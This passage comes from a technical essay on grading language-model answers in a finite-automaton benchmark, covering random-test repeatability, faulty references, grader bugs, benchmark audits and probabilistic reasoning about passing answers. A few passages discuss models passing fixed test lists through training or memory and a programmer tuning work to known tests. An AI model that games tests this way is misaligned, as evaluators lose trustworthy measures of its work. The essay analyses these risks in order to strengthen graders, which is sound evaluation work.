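| Mean time from first submission to solution | 394 seconds | 245 seconds | 264 seconds |
| Attempted practice problems abandoned | 44% | 27% | 33% |

The difference in attempts was not statistically significant, but the more detailed feedback saved students time and led them to abandon fewer practice problems. All three groups scored about 9.7 out of 10 on a final problem that allowed one submission and gave no feedback. D'Antoni and colleagues suggest that this problem was too easy, so the study cannot show whether counterexamples taught students more.

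Whether a counterexample or a hint worked better depended on the mistake. For the exercise "ba appears exactly twice", many students built a machine for "at least twice". The hint stated this directly, and only 4% of the students who received it gave up at that point, compared with 10% of those who received the counterexample bababa. Another exercise asked for strings that do not end with b if they start with a. For one common mistake, the tool's hint described the machine's language as strings in which "every symbol after the last occurrence of a is an a". Three of the 11 students who read this hint solved the problem on their next attempt, compared with nine of the 11 who were told that their machine wrongly rejected bab. These groups are small, but the hint's confusing wording probably made it less helpful.

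Students liked tracing a counterexample through their machine one letter at a time, though several wanted more than one counterexample. In a later course in Iceland, D'Antoni and colleagues replaced any overly complicated hint with a counterexample.

The models in the benchmark could not have traced a string this way, because the prompts did not show them their earlier machines. A table of problems solved also would not show time saved or a greater willingness to continue. The student results are therefore a reason to include the artifact with the counterexample, but they don't predict how much a model would gain.

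D'Antoni and colleagues warn that a student may treat a counterexample as a special case instead of looking for the general mistake. A model may do the same. Adding a few states to a DFA is always enough to change its result for one string and no others. A grader that reveals a counterexample should therefore test the next answer on other strings too.

### Does the grader repeat its own results?

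A grader is repeatable if it gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same artifact and reference. A repeatable verdict can still be wrong. For example, a wrong machine will pass every time if the grader uses a fixed list of strings that contains no counterexample to it. But repeatability lets other people find out how a verdict arose and ensures that two models with the same answer receive the same mark.

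Shelat and colleagues describe their program as deterministic, "producing identical results given the same DFA and regular expression". They fix the random seed, the number that determines a generator's sequence, at 42. However, the script sets the seed only once, at the start, and then grades all the files in a directory. According to the Python documentation's *random* page, the module's ordinary functions share one hidden generator. Each DFA's tests therefore continue the sequence where the previous DFA's tests stopped, so the random strings that test a DFA depend on the files graded before it.

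The program gets its list of files from Python's os.listdir function. Python returns file names in whatever order the operating system supplies, as excors (2019) explains in *Distribution quote of the week*. Another participant in that discussion quotes the function's documentation, according to which the list is "in arbitrary order". On Python's bug tracker, eryksun (2018) notes that some file systems, such as NTFS on Windows, keep directories sorted by name. The same answers can therefore be graded in different orders on different computers.

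Even on one computer, the strings for a DFA can change if someone adds or removes another file. The program rejects malformed answers before drawing any random strings, so if one model returns more unreadable files than another, the program tests all its later answers on different strings. Someone who grades a single DFA to check its published verdict will use strings from the start of the random sequence, whichever part the original run used.

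The verdict on a correct DFA never changes, because every string gives the right result, but the verdict on a wrong DFA with rare counterexamples can. A machine that ignores a forbidden word of 12 letters has a 55% chance of passing a random sample. If the same machine appears at two different places in the order, the two verdicts differ with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 50%.

A smaller problem is that the random strings can be in a different order each time the program runs, even with the seed set to 42. The program collects the strings in a set to remove duplicates, then converts the set to a list. The list's order depends on numerical codes called hashes, which Python by default randomizes for strings each time it starts. The reticulate documentation's *py_set_seed* (2024) page, which covers running Python from the statistical language R, calls hash randomization "another common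 source of variable results" and describes a separate option to disable it.

The order cannot change a verdict, because the set contains the same strings whatever the order. But if a machine has more than 100 counterexamples, the order can affect which ones the program saves. For GPT-5.1's 33-state machine, the 42 saved counterexamples from the exhaustive test are the same in every run, but the other 58 can vary.

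File order has caused real errors in research software. In 2019 a team in Hawaii found that widely used scripts for calculating NMR chemical shifts, which help chemists work out the structure of molecules, gave different results on different operating systems. Chemistry World reported that the result was right on Windows 10 and slightly wrong on Linux, and that other publications had cited the 2014 code more than 150 times. The scripts matched two lists of files by position, as excors explains, so unsorted lists paired the wrong files. According to ChemistryViews, the team corrected the scripts to sort the files and warn users of possible problems. The benchmark's grader is less vulnerable because it finds each reference by its file name, so file order affects which strings it tests but not which reference it uses.

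### A repair

The grader can create a separate generator for each problem and seed it with the problem's identifier. According to the Python documentation, separate generators do not share state, and a string can serve as a seed. The seed should not come from the answer's file name, which in this benchmark includes the time of the request, or from Python's built-in hash of a string, which would bring back the randomization. The program should also take its letters from the reference in a fixed order. It currently uses the alphabet listed in the artifact, so an answer that lists b before a gets strings with the two letters swapped.

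With these changes, every answer to a problem would be tested on the same strings in any one version of Python. To keep the strings the same in later versions, the grader should store them, because most of the random module's algorithms may change between versions, according to the Python documentation. The documentation exempts the basic function that returns a number between 0 and 1, but the grader uses other functions to choose lengths and letters.

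A list of 2,000 strings over a two-letter alphabet takes up about 24 kilobytes, so it is easy to store. If the list also includes the reference's result for each string, other people can repeat the test without Python's regular-expression engine. Sorting the strings by length and then alphabetically also makes the saved counterexamples repeatable.

### Fixed or fresh tests

A stored list makes scores comparable because every model gets the same tests. But if the list is public, it may end up in a model's training data, and training a model against the grader may reward answers that are right on the listed strings but wrong on others. A wrong answer that passes once will also pass every time the test is repeated.

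Drawing new strings for each run makes the tests harder to anticipate and lets repeated runs provide new evidence. The machine that ignores a 12-letter forbidden word passes five independent samples with probability 0.55⁵, or about 5%, whereas rerunning the same list adds no information. But new strings also make scores vary between runs. If ten of 180 answers contain errors of this kind, the number that pass has a standard deviation of about 1.6, or 0.9 percentage points of the total score. That is small compared with the gaps between the three models in the benchmark, but it could reverse the order of two models with close scores.

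A benchmark can compare models on a stored list of strings, then draw a second list at random after the answers have arrived. Nobody can prepare for the second list because it doesn't exist until then, and publishing its seed with the results lets others reproduce it. When an exact equivalence check is available, the benchmark can use that instead and needs no list of strings.

Repeatable grading does not make the whole experiment repeatable. Shelat and colleagues set the temperature to 0, but they acknowledge that a model may still answer the same prompt differently, for instance because the provider has updated it or runs it on several machines. They also report using an identical prompt for retries, whereas the printed script adds a request to return only the DFA. Storing each raw answer, as the script does, lets other people repeat the grading. Researchers have to ask the model the same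 questions several times to find out how much a score depends on chance in its output.

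## Faults in the reference and in the grader

An exact equivalence check proves that the artifact and the reference describe the same language, but this may not be the language the question asked for. Suppose the person who writes the reference for the third-to-last-letter exercise leaves out the last (a+b):

(a+b)\*a(a+b)

This expression describes the strings whose second-to-last letter is a. A perfect equivalence checker would fail all three models' correct machines and pass a four-state machine that solves the wrong problem.

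A wrong reference causes both false fails and false passes. A question with two readings mainly causes false fails, because the reference encodes only one of them. A grader that parses the artifact or the reference incorrectly can cause either error. Running more test strings does not fix any of these faults.

### A question with two readings

In the benchmark's fourth-to-last-letter problem, the substring bb may "not appear before any 'a'". Shelat and colleagues count aabbaba as a violation, so they mean that no a may come anywhere after bb. But the phrase could also mean that bb must not appear before any a has appeared, which would rule out only strings that begin with bb.

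Grok's 29-state machine is exactly right under this second reading. It rejects every string that begins with bb and accepts any other string whose fourth-from-last letter is an a. GPT-5.1's and Gemini's machines are wrong under both readings, but like Grok's, they apply the ban only at the start of the string. The three models may share a mistake, or the wording may be unclear. One problem out of 180 hardly changes the score, but the paper uses this one as its main illustration of how models fail.

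The two readings first differ on the string abba, so stating in the question that abba is not in the language would have removed the ambiguity.

Another of the handwritten problems numbers five fruit syrups from 0 to 4 and defines three flavours: mango and grape (24), orange, lemon and grape (014), and banana and mango (32). The machine must accept the strings that make up a flavour. The language has three strings if the order of the syrups matters, ten if it does not, and infinitely many if syrups may also repeat. The reference encodes only one of these languages, and a model cannot determine which from the problem statement.

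### Turning words into a reference

The grader compares each artifact with a regular expression, so someone has to write one for every problem posed in words. The script that queries the models has a single field for the expression, and it both inserts the field's contents into the prompt and stores them for the grader. If the field held an English sentence, Python would usually compile it as a pattern that matches only that sentence. The grader would then fail a correct machine and pass one that rejects everything. The team presumably handled problems posed in words another way, but the paper does not describe it.

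Mathematicians face a similar task when they state theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 formal statements and sorts the unfaithful ones by where the fault arose. The original text may be clear but translated wrongly, it may leave out details, or it may differ from what its author intended. The project has corrected 291 unfaithful statements, at least 83% of which were mistranslations.

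Formal statements can still contain mistakes after careful human review. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean by hand, and their team reviewed each statement in depth. An audit by AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations (22%).

In another seven papers, the audit found that the published theorem was missing assumptions. One theorem gives an upper bound with a factor of log ℓ but does not require ℓ ≥ 2. If ℓ = 1, the bound is zero and the theorem is false. When the team had noticed such gaps during its own review, it had asked the papers' authors what they meant.

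Trying to prove a formal statement can also show that it was translated incorrectly. *Formal Conjectures* describes regular runs of automated provers that try to prove or disprove the entries in its collection, and these runs mainly reveal faulty translations. This works well for mistakes that make a statement false or trivial, but a mistake that makes a theorem slightly weaker may go unnoticed, because the weaker version is also true.

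For automata, a stronger check is to have two people write the reference independently and compare the results with an exact equivalence algorithm. If the references differ, the algorithm returns a shortest string on which they disagree, such as abba. The question's author can then decide whether one of them is wrong or the question needs rewording. Two people can still make the same mistake, so the author should also label a few short strings by hand, some in the language and some outside it.

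### Weaknesses in the published code

The benchmark's grading program has several weaknesses that could produce wrong verdicts, but there is no evidence that any of them changed the published results.

#### The artifact chooses the alphabet

The program takes its test letters from the artifact, so no test string contains a letter that the artifact omits, and the check for missing transitions ignores that letter too. One benchmark problem over a, b and c requires, among other things, that the number of c's be a multiple of 3. A machine that lists only a and b would wrongly pass if it handled those two letters correctly. The prompt tells the model which alphabet to use, so this would be an odd mistake, and a human inspector would probably notice it.

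If the artifact lists only one letter, the program never finishes, because it tries to collect 2,000 different random strings of up to 15 letters and only 16 exist, one for each length from 0 to 15. A model could trigger this by omitting one of two letters, and so could a valid textbook exercise, such as accepting the strings of a's whose length is a multiple of 3. The program writes its summary table only after grading every file, so a hang would have left no table, and whoever ran it would have noticed.

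Symbols of more than one character, such as bkc6 in the chess problem, cause false fails. The program joins the symbols of a test string and reads the result one character at a time. Because b is not in the alphabet, it counts the string as rejected. Every machine with such symbols therefore appears to reject everything except possibly the empty string. A correct machine would fail as soon as the test included the moves of the Ruy Lopez opening.

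The saved record of each answer already contains the problem's alphabet. The program could compare the artifact's list with this alphabet, build the test strings from it, and keep each string as a list of symbols.

#### File names and repeated transitions

To find the reference for an answer, the program takes the answer's file name without its extension and looks for a saved record whose name starts with it. If the answer is called r1, the records r1, r10 and r12 all match, and the program uses whichever the operating system lists first. If that is r10, a correct answer to problem 1 would usually fail because it is compared with the reference for problem 10. The query script prevents this by adding the time of the request to each name, so the fault would occur only if someone renamed the files. Requiring the whole name to match would remove the risk.

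If a model writes two transitions for the same state and letter, Python's JSON reader keeps the second and discards the first. The program then grades a valid DFA that differs from what the model wrote, and the answer may pass.

#### Answers missing from the summary

The program saves a report on every artifact, but its summary table leaves out those with an unreadable file, an invalid format, or a reference that the program cannot find or compile. The paper counts malformed outputs as failures. If 36 of 180 answers are right and 30 are malformed, the success rate is 20% (36/180) by the paper's method but 24% (36/150) when calculated from the table.

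The step-by-step prompts also allow a model to return a short error message if it cannot construct a DFA. This message has an invalid format, so it is left out of the table as well. Under that calculation, a model would be penalized less for giving up than for submitting a wrong DFA.

GPT-5.1's direct score and its two step-by-step scores all fit a total of 150 problems. If 30 of the 180 problems had dropped out each time, missing references would be a more likely cause than malformed answers, because the number of malformed answers should vary between prompts. The team may also have used only 150 problems. Grok's scores fit neither 150 nor 180, so the percentages are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

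#### Textbook notation in Python

The program passes the reference to Python, whose notation differs from that of most automata textbooks. The meanings in the last column follow Python's *Regular expression operations*.

| Reference contains | Textbook meaning | Python's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `a+b` | a or b | one or more a's, then b |
| `a + b` | a or b | a, two or more spaces, then b |
| `b*+a` | any number of b's, or a | error up to version 3.10; from 3.11, as many b's as possible, then a |
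| `ε` | the empty string | the Greek letter ε |

If the third-to-last-letter expression reached Python with its plus signs unchanged, its shortest match would be aabab, and all three models' correct machines would fail on aaa, the eighth test string. Even if the plus sign were replaced, an expression containing ε + a, like one of the paper's hard examples, would require an a that should be optional.

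The third row of the table is the most troublesome because the result depends on the Python version. Shelat and colleagues used 3.10 or later. On 3.10 the program would report that it could not compile the reference, while on 3.11 it would grade the artifact against the wrong language without warning.

The stored expressions are probably in Python's notation, since the paper's sample entry uses | for "or" and the script that rates difficulty counts that symbol. The plus signs appear in the paper's text and in the prompts that give models hints.

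### What audits of other benchmarks found

Programming benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a bug report for an open-source program and has to fix the bug. The grader runs tests that the program's developers wrote for their own fix. OpenAI released this set of 500 tasks in 2024, after three experts had independently reviewed each task. Epoch AI, a research group, called the benchmark's error rate relatively low.

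OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a much less favourable audit. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require particular details of the implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the task does not mention | 18.8% |
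| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| Total | 59.4% |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working solution that gives the function a different name fails. Another task describes one fault, but its tests also check that two others are fixed.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, which means at least 16% of the 500 are faulty. Choosing tasks this way is good for finding false fails but would miss most false passes, which occur on tasks that models seem to solve.

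Faulty tests can also reward memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 of the tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the program's release notes. This kind of fault would be especially damaging to a benchmark like that of Shelat and colleagues, which is meant to separate reasoning from recall.

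OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks. Engineers, working in groups of five per task, identified 249.

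This audit also found tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass. Engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The best models now pass 80.3% of the benchmark and fail only about 144 tasks, so they must pass at least 56 of the 200 that the agents identified as broken. Passing a broken task is little evidence of a model's ability.

A benchmark of formal answers can also make a problem too easy. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reviews a collection of competition problems with formal versions in Lean. For some problems, the formal version contained the answer that the worded version asked for, so a model only had to prove it. Other worded problems came with a wrong solution.

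Tests that require a particular implementation are less of a risk for automata, because the result of a test string depends only on whether the machine accepts it. The nearest equivalent in the benchmark is the human inspection, which requires the states to have sensible meanings. The faulty reference queries in BIRD are a closer parallel to the problem in grading automata, because in both cases the grader compares an answer with a single reference that may be wrong.

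### A proof of the wrong property

Formal proof has the same limitation. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three questions about machine-written programs with proofs:

- Does the verifier accept the proof?
- Does the proof refer to the specification?
- Does the specification express what the user wanted?

Researchers reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in prover, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7. On the HumanEval programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no condition on their output, so Dafny had checked properties such as termination but not whether the result was right. Only 1.9% had an output condition that referred to the separate specification.

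A program can contain a good condition without referring to a separate specification, so the 1.9% is not the share of meaningful proofs. Of the attempts, 92.6% passed HumanEval's original tests and 77.4% passed a larger set, so at least 249 attempts passed the original tests but failed the larger set.

Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which requires every proof to refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust programming problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) still failed hidden tests. Some specifications may have permitted wrong outputs, as the earlier one for the larger of two numbers did. Errors in the translation to Rust or in the hidden tests could also explain some of the failures, but Vempaty and colleagues do not estimate how many.

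One way to test a specification directly is to turn it into a program and run it on known right and wrong outputs. Vempaty and colleagues ran this check and others for the 1,316 programs from the second set that were verified and had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 passed every check.

For automata, a proof of equivalence answers only the first of the three questions. The second is then whether the grader compared the artifact with the right reference and over the right alphabet, and the third is whether that reference matches the question the model was asked.

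### Testing the grader

Running a grader on artifacts known to be correct or incorrect measures its error rates. The false fail rate is the share of correct artifacts it fails, and the miss rate is the share of incorrect artifacts it passes.

A program can easily make many correct artifacts from one correct DFA by renaming states, splitting a state in two or adding states that no string reaches. The grader should pass all of them. If 300 independently chosen correct artifacts all pass, then by the rule of three the false fail rate for artifacts of that kind is at most 1% with 95% confidence. The set should cover every problem and every type of alphabet, because most of the weaknesses described above affect only certain problems.

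The correct artifacts should not come from the expression the grader uses. If a program converted a misread expression to a DFA, the two would agree despite the misreading. The benchmark's generated problems avoid this because the team derived the expression and the reference DFA from the same NFA by different methods. If Shelat and colleagues used this grader to validate their references, a stray plus sign or ε would have made correct DFAs fail.

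A program can produce wrong artifacts by making small changes to correct ones, as Marinov and colleagues did with Java code. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) calls this mutation testing. The eight-state machine for the third-to-last-letter exercise has 16 transitions, and each can be redirected to seven other states, which gives 112 altered machines, all of them wrong. The benchmark's exhaustive test is a proof for machines of this size, so the grader should reject every one. If any passes, the grader's code has a bug.

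Other exercises measure how good the tests are. In the machine for the forbidden word abbaababbab, redirecting the transition that completes the word makes the machine accept everything. As calculated earlier, the altered machine has a 17% chance of passing a fresh random sample.

*LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large programming tasks, shows how much a grader can improve when its developers test it on deliberately altered solutions. They changed one section of a task's requirements, then had language models alter the reference solution to match. They kept 1,688 altered solutions that still passed the tests for existing functions but behaved differently from the reference in a specific situation. The original tests for the new functions caught 61.08% of these, and the strengthened tests caught 95.97%, reducing the misses from 657 to 68. The developers used the altered solutions to find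 gaps in the tests, so the strengthened tests may do less well on other kinds of mistakes.

An altered program sometimes behaves exactly like the original. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that no algorithm can always recognize such cases and leaves them in its calculations because they are rare. With DFAs, an exact equivalence check can identify them all, and removing them keeps them from adding uncertainty to the miss rate.

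The alterations also have to reach the part of the program that decides the verdict. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) reports that changes to the format of questions in two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, never reached the scoring program. In a third, CrowS-Pairs, five of six methods had no effect because they edited the question while the scorer read only the answer choices. A similar mistake is possible with the automaton benchmark, which saves each answer both as raw text and as a parsed table. Altering the raw text would have no effect, because the grader takes only the reference from the file that contains it.

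Random changes to a correct machine may be easier to detect than the mistakes that models make. Evaluators should therefore also test the grader on real wrong answers, which an exact check can identify, and report its miss rate separately for small and large machines. They can test human reviewers the same way, by adding altered machines to the DFAs being inspected and counting how many errors the reviewers miss. Adding correct machines with unusual states would show how many right answers the reviewers reject.

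## What "likely correct" can mean

The benchmark's grader returns likely_correct when a machine has no missing transitions and no counterexamples among the tested strings. A reader could take the verdict to mean any of these:

- The artifact and the reference agree on every string that the grader ran.
- They rarely disagree on strings drawn the way the grader drew them.
- The artifact is probably equivalent to the reference.

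Passing every test proves that an answer agrees with the reference on the tested strings, and it supports a low mismatch rate at a stated level of confidence. The probability that the two are equivalent also depends on where the answer came from, which can't be determined by testing the answer.

### Agreement on the tested strings

If the grader is sound, a pass means the machine is correct on every string tested. With a two-letter alphabet, these include all 127 strings of up to six letters, so someone who will only use the machine on strings that short needs no further guarantee.

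Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. The newsletter article *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra knew of exceptions. If a function has finitely many inputs, a tester can try them all. Even if it has infinitely many, a pass rules out bugs on the inputs tested. Automata are another exception. For the third-to-last-letter exercise, 35 strings are enough to rule out every wrong machine with at most eight states.

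In *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, Howden (1976) calls a set of tests reliable for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program is wrong. A program that passes a reliable set is therefore correct. Every program has a reliable set, because one counterexample is enough if the program is wrong and any set will do if it is right. But to choose the set this way, the tester must already know whether the program is right. Howden proves that no algorithm can find a reliable set for every program. An algorithm can find one for comparing two DFAs with m and n states, because the strings of up to m + n − 2 letters are always a reliable set.

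### A low mismatch rate

If an answer has no mismatches on the benchmark's roughly 3,915 random draws, the rule of three bounds its mismatch rate at about 0.077% with 95% confidence. This bound also covers strings the grader did not run, as long as they come from the same distribution.

*Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (Hamlet, 1985) distinguishes "probably correct" from "unlikely to fail in use". A low mismatch rate shows at most that a program is unlikely to fail in use, and only if the test inputs resemble the real ones. Hamlet's example is a program that processes radar signals. Real signals have a structure that almost no random input has, so random inputs may never exercise the cases that matter.

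An automaton's error rate also depends on which strings it is tested on. The machine that ignores the forbidden word abbaababbab is wrong on 0.046% of strings drawn from the benchmark's distribution, but on about 99% of random strings of 10,000 letters, because nearly all of those contain the word.

Hamlet also objects that the result combines two probabilities, a failure rate and a confidence level. For example, 45 draws without a failure justify all of these statements:

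- The failure rate is below 10%, with 99% confidence.
- The failure rate is below 5%, with 90% confidence.
- The failure rate is below 1%, with 36% confidence.

It is unclear which of them a tester should care about. Hamlet wanted a single number instead, the probability that no failing input exists, and adapted a result from Leslie Valiant's theory of machine learning to get it. Suppose each draw has at least a 1/h chance of producing some event. N(h, S) is the number of draws needed to bring the chance of seeing fewer than S such events below 1/h. Hamlet sets S = 2, for the two outcomes, success and failure, and h = 1/(1 − c), where c is the desired probability of correctness. If N(h, 2) draws all succeed, Hamlet concludes that the program is correct with probability c.

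For c = 0.99, h is 100 and the definition gives N = 662. But the guarantee covers only events with a chance of at least 1/h, here 1%, so the tests can miss rarer failures. The machine that ignores the 11-letter word passes 662 tests drawn from the benchmark's distribution about 74% of the time. Under Hamlet's theory, it would then be considered correct with probability 99%. Hamlet uses a simpler upper bound on N, which requires more draws, but any fixed number can still miss rare enough failures. The argument establishes only 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, which again combines two probabilities.

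### The probability of perfection

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, distinguish the two ideas. They call a system perfect if it will never fail, however long it is used. They treat a program as a random selection from all those that the same problem and development process might have produced, and define the probability of perfection as the share of those programs that are perfect. This definition fits language models well, since one can actually draw many answers from the same model and count the correct ones.

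A machine with a mismatch rate as low as 0.077% has only about a 0.05% chance of getting through 10,000 independent uses without an error, while a perfect machine is certain to. In *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues give the chance that a system will never fail in its lifetime as one reason to estimate the probability of perfection directly.

Using the probability of perfection also makes it easier to assess two safety systems together. Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the UK, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The other is simple enough that it might be. If the complex system fails on a given demand with probability A, and the simple one is imperfect with probability B, then both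 fail with probability at most A × B, because both can fail only if the simple system is imperfect, and whether it is imperfect does not depend on the demand. One cannot multiply two failure rates in the same way, because a demand that causes one system to fail is often difficult for the other.

The same caution applies to the benchmark's two-stage marking. Suppose the program misses 5% of wrong machines and the human reviewers miss 20%. The two stages together miss 1% only if their misses are independent. The combined miss rate could be as high as 5% if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors as the program.

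### Calculating the probability that a pass is right

Let p be the share of artifacts in some population that are right, before any testing, and let b be the miss rate, the share of wrong artifacts that pass. If the grader and the reference are sound, every right artifact passes. The artifacts that pass therefore consist of a share p that are right and a share (1 − p)b that are wrong, and the probability that a passing artifact is right is

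p / (p + (1 − p)b).

Suppose b is 5% and a model gets 210 of 1,000 answers right. About 40 of the 790 wrong answers pass, so 84% of the roughly 250 passing answers are right. With the same b, the probability that a passing answer is right is 97% for p = 0.59 and 99% for p = 0.84, but only 17% for p = 0.01. A low miss rate therefore doesn't by itself make a passing answer likely to be correct.

The three values of p are close to published scores: GPT-5.1 and Grok on the new problems, and GPT-5.1 on the familiar ones. But a published score is a pass rate P, which already includes any false passes. Since P = p + (1 − p)b, the share of right answers is

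p = (P − b) / (1 − b).

The table applies this correction for several assumed miss rates. Each cell gives the corrected score, followed by the probability that a passing answer is right.

| Assumed miss rate | GPT-5.1, new problems (P = 20.67%) | Grok, new problems (P = 59.12%) | GPT-5.1, familiar problems (P = 84.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.9%; 96% | 58.7%; 99% | 84.0%; 99.8% |
| 5% | 16.5%; 80% | 57.0%; 96% | 83.4%; 99% |
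| 10% | 11.9%; 57% | 54.6%; 92% | 82.4%; 98% |
| 20% | 0.8%; 4% | 48.9%; 83% | 80.3%; 95% |

With b at 5%, the correction lowers GPT-5.1's score on new problems from 84% to 80%, roughly as much as chance alone might move a score on 180 problems. The drop from familiar to new problems widens from 64 points to 67. The correction therefore matters little for the paper's main finding, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to use one of the passing machines.

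The miss rate b also cannot exceed the pass rate P, because even a model that was always wrong would pass at rate b. GPT-5.1's score on the new problems therefore suggests that at most about 21% of its wrong answers passed.

If the marking also rejects a share f of correct answers, as human inspection might, the correction becomes p = (P − b) / (1 − b − f). With b and f both at 5%, GPT-5.1's corrected score is 17.4%.

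None of these values of b comes from the benchmark, so b would have to be measured. An exact equivalence check on the passing answers would identify the false passes, and b is the number of false passes divided by the total number of wrong answers, including those that failed the tests. If none of 60 wrong answers passed, then by the rule of three, b would be at most 5% with 95% confidence.

For database queries, hand labels already allow such a calculation. In the sample that Chen and colleagues checked, 49.7% of the queries passed on BIRD's official databases and 36.2% were equivalent to the reference, so about 73% of the queries that passed were equivalent.

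### From a population to one artifact

The formula uses shares of a population. Applying it to a particular machine that has just passed requires four premises:

1. Wrong artifacts usually fail such tests, so b is small.
2. This artifact comes from the population for which someone estimated p and b.
3. Knowledge of the tests did not shape the artifact.
4. The reference is right.

*A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications* (Bernot, 1992) describes premises of this kind as the gap between passing a test and being correct. It states them as explicit hypotheses, and the number of tests a program needs depends on how strong they are.

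### Do wrong artifacts usually fail?

The premise only concerns the mistakes that language models actually make, so it can hold even though, for any fixed list of strings, some wrong machine passes.

*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) relies on a similar premise about people. Its competent programmer hypothesis is that someone who understands the task writes a program that is either correct or close to a correct one. The tester looks for inputs that distinguish the program from every program that is close to it but not equivalent.

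If the program gives the right result on all those inputs, the hypothesis implies that it is correct. Suppose the correct program is one of its neighbours. Both programs give the right result on every test input, so the inputs don't separate them. But the inputs separate the program from every neighbour that is not equivalent to it, so the two must be equivalent. Complete test suites for DFAs use the same reasoning, but they assume a limit on the number of states instead of closeness.

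Finding such inputs can be as hard as deciding equivalence. Budd and colleagues prove that an automatic method for generating them would also decide whether the program is equivalent to any of its neighbours, because one could run both programs on the inputs and compare the outputs. They therefore study a shortcut that separates the program only from versions with one small change. The shortcut works if tests that catch all the small changes also catch the larger ones, a property they call the coupling effect.

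They prove that this holds for some decision tables, which list the actions to take under each combination of yes-or-no conditions, but they also give a case where it fails. In one table, the action depends on whether conditions 1 and 3 have the same value, and in another, it depends on whether conditions 2 and 4 do. The tables agree on eight of the 16 possible inputs, and those eight are enough to catch every small change to the first table. If the second table is the correct one, the first passes all eight tests but is wrong on the other eight inputs.

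For some kinds of answer, a mathematical proof can replace the assumption about typical mistakes. Howden (1982) defines completeness relative to a stated class of errors and cites a result by Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton that a randomly chosen input will almost certainly reveal wrong coefficients in an arithmetic expression. For example, two different polynomials in one variable with degree at most 5 agree at no more than five points. A random whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 therefore separates them with probability at least 99.9995%, however the mistake arose. Random testing of DFAs has no comparable guarantee, because two different DFAs can agree on almost every string of the lengths tested.

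The mistakes that Shelat and colleagues describe provide some support for the premise. Models read the expression a\*(a+b)(a+b)\*a as "ending with a" and overlooked the (a+b) in the middle. The expression describes the strings of at least two letters that end in a, so this misreading adds only one string, a. Exhaustive testing finds this counterexample on its second string. Another common mistake, in the derivative method, was to replace ε with (a+b)\*. This changes "the string may end here" to "anything may follow", which misclassifies many strings.

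But this catalogue probably contains too few deep errors, and even a small share of them can determine b. Suppose nine in ten wrong machines have errors that the test always finds, while one in ten ignores a forbidden word of 13 letters. The latter kind has an 84% chance of passing, so b is 8.4%. Doubling the number of random draws lowers b only to 7.0%.

According to Littlewood and Rushby, long experience without failures should increasingly persuade people that a system is perfect, rather than that it has a tiny failure rate. The formula supports this, since more tests lower b while correct artifacts still pass. But the example shows that confidence in correctness can grow slowly. It seems reasonable to expect most wrong answers in the benchmark to fail, but there is no basis yet for a figure such as 5%.

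### Is this artifact typical?

An artifact belongs to many populations, each with its own p and b. For example, GPT-5.1's 33-state machine for the fourth-to-last-letter problem belongs to the set of all GPT-5.1's answers, the set of its answers to new problems, and the set of all models' answers with more than 30 states.

The choice can change the result completely. Suppose half of a benchmark's problems are easy and half are hard:

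| Problems | Right answers | Miss rate | Right passes per 1,000 answers | False passes per 1,000 answers | Probability that a pass is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 1% | 250 | 2.5 | 99% |
| Hard | 5% | 10% | 25 | 47.5 | 34% |
| All | 27.5% | 5.5–6.9% | 275 | 50 | 85% |

The overall miss rate is 6.9% of all wrong answers, while the plain average of the two rates is 5.5%. The overall figure of 85% is accurate for a randomly chosen passing answer, but far too low for an easy problem and far too high for a hard one.

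A grader can reduce this problem by grouping answers by relevant features, such as the number of states in the artifact and the length of the reference expression, and estimating p and b separately for each group. Very narrow groups contain too few answers to give reliable estimates, so choosing the groups still takes some judgment. For some groups, b doesn't have to be estimated. In the third-to-last-letter exercise, b is zero for artifacts with at most eight states, because the exhaustive test catches all the wrong ones.

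Estimates also go out of date as models improve. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to find. If 95% of its answers are right and half of the wrong ones pass, a passing answer is right 97% of the time. Almost all of that probability comes from the model's general reliability, since the test raised it by only two points.

### Did the tests shape the artifact?

Hamlet suggests imagining the programmer as an antagonist. A programmer who knew the tests in advance could adjust a program to pass them while leaving it wrong on other inputs. The rate at which the tests miss honest mistakes would then be irrelevant.

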